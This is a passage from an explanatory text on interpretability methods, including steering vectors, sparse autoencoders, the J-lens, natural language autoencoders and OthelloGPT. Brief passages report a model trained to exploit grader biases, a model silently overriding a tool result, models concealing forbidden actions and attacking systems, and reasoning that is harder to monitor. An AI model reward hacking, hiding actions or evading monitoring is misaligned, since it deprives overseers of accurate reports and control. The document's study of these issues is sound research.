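For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = (3, 4)$, so that the whole swap changes the score by 3. Swapping along $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ changes it by 4, and swapping along the perpendicular direction $(1, -2)/\sqrt5$ changes it by −1. Swapping along the first direction has a larger effect than the whole swap, but that doesn't make the direction a purer representation of the concept.

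DAS usually trains on an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, which favours directions with exaggerated effects. In one small model, at the last point before the output, a DAS direction changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of producing the largest possible effect. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess. They recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole vector alongside that of any learned swap.

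That comparison cannot catch every problem. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. They illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. On input $x$, the neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron stores $x$, but nothing reads it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Only the third does the real work. Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, and swap along $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve the third neuron at all. The difference between the two vectors is $(2, 0, 2)$, and the swap gives

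$$(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2(1) + 1 = 3.$$

The swap produces exactly the same output as the source input, and as swapping all three neurons. But it does so by using the difference in the first neuron to switch on the second, which never happens on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting $d$ into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, then repeating the swap with only the first part. In this example, that part is the second neuron, whose value is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears, which shows that it was an illusion. An effect that survived would have been evidence for a genuine pathway. It is uncertain how often this illusion occurs in real models, since other researchers dispute one of the cases that Makelov and colleagues attribute to it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*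 (2025) discusses the wider problem that interventions can create activation vectors unlike any the network normally produces.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering by a difference of means works on average for many behaviours, but it is unreliable for individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun appended the two possible answers to 250 questions, averaged the differences between the activation vectors at the answers, and added the result to the model's activations on 500 new questions. The intended answer became less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for the easiest behaviour to steer to 50% for the hardest.

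Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. One was the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. The other was how well the two groups of answers separate along the difference of means,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12 (v_+ + v_-)}},$$

where $m_\pm$ and $v_\pm$ are the means and variances of the projections. In the earlier example, $d'$ is about 2.4 along $(2, 1)$.

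When the individual differences point in many directions, they cancel when averaged into a steering vector. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. A single vector cannot steer every input correctly if the inputs need different changes.

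Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors were quite different, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well, and the same behaviours remained hard to steer. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction for a steering vector to follow.

Braun also found that a linear probe could fully separate the two groups of answers even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but tested the probe on the same 1,000 activation vectors used to train it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so the result is weak evidence that these behaviours can be read from the model's activations. Control tasks and new test data guard against this mistake.

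Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion weights and 38 data sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

in which each trace adds up the variances of all the coordinates within one group. In the example with $\delta = (2, 1)$, it is $5/(1.25 + 1.25) = 2$. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they measured as how fast the model's preference for the intended answer rose as they added more of the vector. The average cosine between the individual differences and their mean did almost as well. The number of dimensions that the differences occupied was a poor predictor.

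To see why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activation vectors that mixed a known feature direction with many others. A high ratio mostly indicated that the difference of means was close to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering may fail because the examples yield the wrong direction, whereas Braun's explanation is that no right direction exists. The simulation can't show which explanation is correct, because Bhattarai and Alhanai built a true direction into it. Both studies are correlational and use multiple-choice answers, so their predictors may work less well for free-form text. Still, anyone who has the examples can compute the predictors before trying to steer.

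### Whether a direction survives further training

A direction computed for one version of a model may not suit a later version. Nabi computed the direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in the original Qwen3-0.6B and in a public version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each direction was a difference of means computed from the same 400 prompts. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers. It was high in the first layers and fell to 0.17 around the middle of the network. Linear probes trained separately on each model gave nearly the same average similarity, 0.445.

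Reinforcement learning changed the direction of the difference between the two groups, but they remained almost perfectly separable. The best probe was 99.75% accurate before this extra training and 99.5% after it.

The result covers one small model and one distinction, which may be largely a matter of vocabulary, as the word-based classifier showed. Nabi did no causal tests. The old direction might also still work fairly well in the new model, because a cosine of 0.45 is far above the 0.03 or so typical of random vectors in 1,024 dimensions. But the result still shows that a new probe's success on the updated model is not evidence that the old direction still works. Anyone who monitors or steers a model along a fixed direction would have to retest it after each round of training, or recompute it from the same labelled examples.

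## Finding directions without labels

Probes, differences of means and distributed alignment search all look for a feature that someone has already thought of. Researchers who don't suspect that a model represents whether its user is a native English speaker won't collect the examples needed to find that direction. Unsupervised methods find patterns in a large collection of activation vectors, and researchers then work out what the patterns mean.

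Without labels, both the strengths and the directions in the equation $h \approx s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots$ are unknown, and infinitely many combinations fit the same vectors equally well. Choosing among them requires a further assumption about how the network stores its features. The most common is that a layer has a very large number of features, but only a few are present at a time.

### The sparse autoencoder

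An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this for another network's activation vectors, using only a few active units out of a large set. Barez and colleagues trace the method to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning from the 1990s. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

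The first formula is the *encoder* and the second is the *decoder*. The unit vectors $d_i$ form the *dictionary*, and each has a vector $e_i$ for reading its strength and a constant $c_i$. The vector $e_i$ can differ from $d_i$, as it did for French. The vector $b$ is roughly the average activation vector.

Training adjusts all of these, and leaves the original model alone, to lower

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

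The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of strength. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every $d_i$ and halving every $f_i$ would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The two-neuron layer from earlier, with French along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and legal text along $(0.8, -0.6)$, shows the effect of the penalty. The table gives the total strength needed by each of three dictionaries that rebuild the texts perfectly. The first has an item for each direction along the neuron axes, the second has the two true features, and the third has those two features plus an item in the direction of French contracts.

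| Text | Activation vector | Neuron axes | French, legal | French, legal, "French contract" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| English contract | (4, −3) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| French contract | (7, 1) | 8 | 10 | 7.1 |

The true features have a lower penalty than the axes if French contracts are rarer than the other two kinds of text combined. If French contracts are more common than that, the axes have the lower penalty, so minimizing the penalty finds the right directions only when the features are sparse. The last column has the lowest penalty of all, although the network built the French contract from two features and has no third one.

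Researchers name an item and check its description much as they do for a neuron, starting with the texts that activate the item most. They test whether the model uses the item's direction by steering along it.

### TopK and transcoders

The penalty also makes estimated strengths too low. If an item's true strength is $s$ and nothing else is active, the estimate $f$ that minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $f = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 5 is estimated as 4.5.

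*TopK* autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest activations for each vector and set the rest to zero, so $k$ sets the sparsity directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to train a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4 activations. *JumpReLU* autoencoders learn a threshold for each item and set its activation to zero if it falls below that threshold, leaving it unchanged otherwise.

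A *transcoder*'s encoder reads the input of an MLP layer and its decoder predicts that layer's output, so its items describe a step of computation and not just the state at one point. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, an item reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, diagrams of which items caused which others on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

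### From a one-layer model to the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the method with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied a dictionary of 4,096 items most closely. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median dictionary item scored 12. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which one item was active. No single neuron was similarly specific to Arabic script.

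Lee and colleagues recount that, at about the same time, another group found interpretable features in Pythia-70M, including one for words beginning with "w". Both models were tiny, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people used.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders to learn dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million items, without labels, from the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. One item was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held this item at ten times its highest normal strength, the model claimed to be the bridge. Other items corresponded to errors in code, flattering praise and keeping secrets.

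Fewer than 300 items were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had items for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an item depended heavily on how often it appeared in the data. About 65% of the items in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active anywhere in a large sample of text.

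### Crosscoders

Because the residual stream carries a feature through many layers, separate SAEs at each layer find it again and again, and it isn't obvious which items match. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for all the layers at once. Each item has a single strength but a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\,l}$ for every layer $l$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l e_i^{\,l} \cdot h_l + c_i\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = b_l + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,l}.$$

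The loss sums the reconstruction errors over the layers and adds a penalty of $\lambda f_i \sum_l \|d_i^{\,l}\|$ for each item. The vectors no longer have a fixed length, so an item that matters only in the early layers can have a vector near zero in the late ones. A feature can also point in a different direction at each layer, which fits the finding that a concept's direction changes a lot between layers.

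The layers can also come from different networks. If $h_1$ comes from a model before fine-tuning and $h_2$ from the same model afterwards, an item with a long vector in both is shared, and an item with a long vector only in the second looks new. Comparing checkpoints saved during pretraining in the same way shows when an item appears and how its direction changes.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that the penalty can make a concept look new in the fine-tuned model when the original model already had it. Suppose a concept has a vector of length 0.3 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one, and the item's strength is 1. The decoder lengths that minimize the loss are $0.3 - \lambda/2$ and $1 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.6$ these are 0 and 0.7, so the item appears to belong to the fine-tuned model alone. Replacing the penalty with a version of TopK removed most of these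 errors.

### Whether the items belong to the model

A dictionary can be interpretable without being *the* list of features that the model uses. Five kinds of evidence suggest that it isn't.

If an autoencoder recovered a fixed list of features, it should find the same list each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items on Llama 3 8B from different random starts. Only 30% of the items had a match in the other dictionary. The result depends on the autoencoder's design and on how strictly one defines a match. Song and colleagues, who argue that the field should make consistency a goal, got better agreement by choosing the settings of TopK autoencoders carefully, reaching an average similarity of 0.80 between runs.

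Items also change with the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, one item for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three more specific items. They saw this as a more detailed description of the same thing. *Absorption* is harder to dismiss. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an item that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". The direction of a separate item for "short" already included the S direction. The table above shows why training would do this. Once the "French contract" item exists, the French item stays off for French contracts, so anyone using it to detect French would miss them all, even though the network still uses its usual direction for French.

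One response is to train *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which have nested dictionaries, so that the first few thousand items must rebuild the activations without the rest. This stops general items from becoming narrower and reduces absorption. But Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that a dictionary of any size gives basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and it split an item for Einstein into items related to scientists, Germany and fame.

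SAE dictionaries also leave out some of the information in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream made a model predict about as well as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Gao and colleagues had measured roughly a tenth for the GPT-4 dictionary. Papers had made the damage look smaller by reporting it relative to the damage from deleting the layer's activations. If deletion raises the loss from 2 to 12 and the autoencoder raises it to 2.2, the autoencoder "recovers" 98% of the loss, yet the typical probability of the correct token has dropped by 18%. Leo Gao agreed with Bushnaq that this measure gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that no one knew how to evaluate the quality of SAEs, but guessed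 that they could be useful anyway.

The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders contain structure that the dictionaries have systematically missed. Engels and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error, which would not be possible if the error were random noise.

The most awkward result for SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who trained them on transformers with random weights and got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. A random network still gives "cat" and "dog" different activation vectors, so an item in the SAE's dictionary can respond to one word, and "the word cat" is an easy description to confirm. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare results of this kind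 to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found that a dead salmon responded to pictures of people's emotions. They want researchers to test each explanation against an explicit alternative.

One defence of SAEs is that the scores are a poor measure and the items may still be good. Bricken and colleagues tried a random network in 2023 and got items for single words, plus others that made little sense to them. Heap and colleagues themselves recommend also measuring how abstract the items are. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found problems on trained networks too. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's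 behaviour. On artificial data with known features, an SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right.

### How useful the items are

Whether SAEs are useful is a separate question from whether they find the true features. For features that people can already name, simpler methods have mostly done better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built from dictionary items with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. They chose conditions in which the dictionary items might be expected to help, such as few examples or wrong labels. The probes built from dictionary items did better on some data sets but had no consistent advantage.

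Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds of request absent from its training data, while probes limited to a few SAE items transferred noticeably worse. The team reduced its work on SAEs in March 2025. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested detection and steering on two Gemma models. A difference of means ranked a text containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for SAE items. For steering, prompting the model worked better than every other method tested.

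Later work has made the steering result less damaging to SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that some SAE features reflect what is in the input while others affect the output, and that people who choose features by their descriptions often pick the first kind. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods that need labels.

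*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general defence of SAEs. A probe for a known concept learns from labels, so it would be surprising if an SAE trained without them did better. The fair test is a search for something unknown. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data worked out what was wrong, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that SAEs were essential, because the teams could also read the training data.

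Anthropic still described SAEs as a valuable tool in June 2026. Dictionary items are useful for discovery if they suggest good hypotheses that researchers can test by other means, even if the items aren't the model's own units. The evidence above is a much more serious problem for the goal of explaining a whole model as a sum of dictionary items.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) object in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a dictionary describes the activations, which are the results of the computation, rather than the weights that perform it. Better training wouldn't fix this. The newer methods each drop a different part of the SAE's approach.

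### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, finds directions by their effect on the model's later output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. Its directions need no dictionary to interpret because each one is named by a token.

Its predecessor, the *logit lens*, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and scores each token as if that layer were the last, by taking the dot product with the token's vector $\gamma(t)$. This tends to fail in early layers, where the stream doesn't yet have the form that the output expects. The J-lens corrects for the layers in between. If one nudges the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the final residual stream moves too, and for small nudges a matrix called the Jacobian relates the two. The J-lens averages this matrix over a thousand prompts, and over the present and all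 later tokens in each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

If we ignore normalisation, a token's score is then $\gamma \cdot (J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^\top \gamma) \cdot h_\ell$. So each token has one direction, $J_\ell^\top \gamma$, at each layer.

Suppose the vector for "rabbit" is $(1, 0)$ and the later layers, on average, add twice the second coordinate to the first:

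$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A middle-layer vector $(0, 3)$ scores 0 for "rabbit" on the logit lens and 6 on the J-lens. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so a direction that leads to "rabbit" on just one prompt by accident doesn't get a high score.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token on the lens was "orange". In another test, the model had to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. Replacing the soccer component with a rugby component made the model answer "Rugby".

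Tokens far outnumber dimensions, so the J-lens directions could together describe any activation vector. The paper therefore considers only sums of a few of them, usually at most 25, with positive strengths, and calls the set of these sums the *J-space*. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer.

To test whether this small part is special, the researchers computed ordinary concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about" a thing, and split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. They then tried to use each part to change the item the model reported thinking of, scaling the changes to the same size. The J-space component brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from re-entering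 the J-space in later layers, its effect disappeared.

The J-lens picks directions for their effect on output tokens, so some connection with what the model says is guaranteed. The failure of the other 93% is more informative, because it shows that most of what a concept vector contains has little to do with whether the model can report the concept. The model may still use that part. On one passage, it correctly continued in the past tense, but "past" appeared on the lens only if the prompt had asked when the events took place, even though the network was using the tense in both cases.

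The method assumes that a concept has a single-token name and that one linear map per layer adequately summarizes everything above it. Readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An improved version from Anthropic, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines these into one linear map per layer, giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. Invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include a replication by Nanda of some of the findings, using a model with public weights. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

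### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* takes up the objection about describing activations. Lucius Bushnaq, whose estimate of the damage from SAEs appears above, developed a version of it at Goodfire with Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top,$$

where component $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. This is the form in which gradient descent adds to the weights in the first place, but many different sums give the same matrix, so the method again needs a way to choose.

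Stochastic Parameter Decomposition splits a model's weights into components, only a few of which matter on any one input. A small extra network estimates each component's importance $g_c(x)$, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A component with an importance of 0 must therefore be one that can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1 without changing the output. A second penalty keeps the importances low, and a third term makes the components add up to the original weights.

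The pentagon's $2 \times 5$ weight matrix has one column $d_i$ for each of the five features, so it is the sum of five components that each read one input and write one direction. Parameter decomposition recovers these five components from what the weights do, and it also handles a larger toy model with 40 features in 10 dimensions. An SAE trained on the pentagon's two-dimensional activations might find the same five directions, but it would have to infer them from how the activations are distributed.

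This approach does not assume that an activation vector is a sum of features with fixed directions. Directions appear only as what a component reads and writes, and several components can work together on a feature that has no single direction. The approach does assume that the computation divides into such simple components. This is true of the toy models because their designers built them that way. The low count of active parts in MLP layers that Linsefors cites comes from this line of work, and is some sign that the approach is also informative about language models.

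### Describing an activation in words

SAEs and the J-lens both describe an activation as a list of items, and a person has to guess how the items fit together. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes the activation in a few paragraphs of text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the vector. Training lowers

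$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earning a higher reward.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To give both copies a good starting point, the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries alone and 60–80% after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered these figures only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

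The method helped explain a problem that nobody had a label for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

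NLA descriptions also contain false claims about the passage in front of the model at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes, which are the ones they most want.

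For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses. In one case, a tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features confirmed this, showing that a feature for "ends with 91" was active before the tool had run.

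NLAs don't assume that features are directions, since a description can express relations and doubts that no weighted sum of items would capture. But intervening on the model still involves directions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and subtracted one vector from the other. Adding the difference to the residual stream changed the rhyme about half the time.

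### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Researchers had struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they were making steady progress in turning activations into text. The need had also become more urgent, because people monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that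 of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, people often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a full decomposition to find out.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they can measure progress. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet knows it is being tested, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

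Both teams are still looking inside models. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

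## Features that form in training without being specified

The clearest evidence that features come from training rather than a designer is in small networks trained on tasks with simple rules. People can work out which features they would expect for such a task and compare them with the ones gradient descent produces.

### Mine and yours in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training games were random sequences of legal moves, so the model could lower its loss by learning which moves are legal, but not by learning which are good. Each move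 was an arbitrary token, and the input did not describe the board.

Researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board anyway by training probes to read the state of every square from the residual stream. Linear probes for black, white and empty did poorly, while probes with a hidden layer did well, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

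| Probe | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Even 75% accuracy shows almost no ability to identify disc colour. Over a full game, about 34 squares hold discs and 30 are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 47 of the 64 squares, or 73%.

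Algebra explains why colour is so hard to read with a linear probe. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move if the product $m = tc$ is 1. If the model stores $t$ along one direction and $m$ along another, black discs land on $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and white discs on $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. No dot product can separate this arrangement, but two ReLU neurons can, as in the earlier French example. The nonlinear probes could therefore compute colour from the two stored features, while the linear probes could not.

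Mine and yours are also simpler features for predicting legal moves than black and white. If the square next to an empty one holds an opponent's disc and the square beyond it holds one of the player's own, the empty square is a legal move, whichever color the player has. One neuron that detects "yours" on the first square and "mine" on the second works for both colors. With directions for black and white, the model would need a neuron for each player, and both neurons would also have to depend on whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise points out that the rules require only the distinction between one's own pieces and the opponent's. It reports similar accuracies and finds that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the model.

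Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding a vector to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An earlier method, which adjusted the activations by gradient descent on a nonlinear probe, left 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02.

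The model had features that the researchers had not anticipated, such as whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Contrary to their expectations, from about the middle of the game it often computed the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board features still changed its predictions late in the game, so the shortcuts seem to supplement those features.

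### Sines and cosines in modular addition

Othello players think in terms of "mine" and "yours", even if the first researchers did not. By contrast, a network trained on modular addition learned features that few people would use for arithmetic. Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them normally and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each number was a separate token, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

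The trained network places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has three steps.

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as this one for two angles $u$ and $v$:
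$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v.$$
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies.

A full turn around a circle ends where it started, so the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each has a weight of 1, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1, and the next number up scores about −2.0. Frequency 1 alone would give these two answers scores of 1 and 0.998, so a network with only that circle would need very large weights to tell them apart.

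The sine and cosine of each frequency each have one direction in the activation space of the 512 MLP neurons, for ten directions in all. When Nanda and colleagues discarded everything outside these ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they discarded the ten and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The neurons are fairly specialised, with a single frequency accounting for at least 85% of the variance in each of 433 of them.

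Lowering the prediction loss only partly explains why these features formed. The network first memorised the training pairs, which brought the training loss close to zero within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it still failed on new pairs. Training also included *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights, and the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network gradually came to rely on the circles while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump known as *grokking*. These networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, however, performance on new pairs improved along with performance on the training pairs.

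Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but researchers long thought they did it in a messier way, because the weights seemed to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to researchers describing the network's features in terms that did not suit the task, as had happened with Othello. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5. Replacing each number with its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the network's representation again consists of a few frequencies.

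### What the data fix and what the random start fixes

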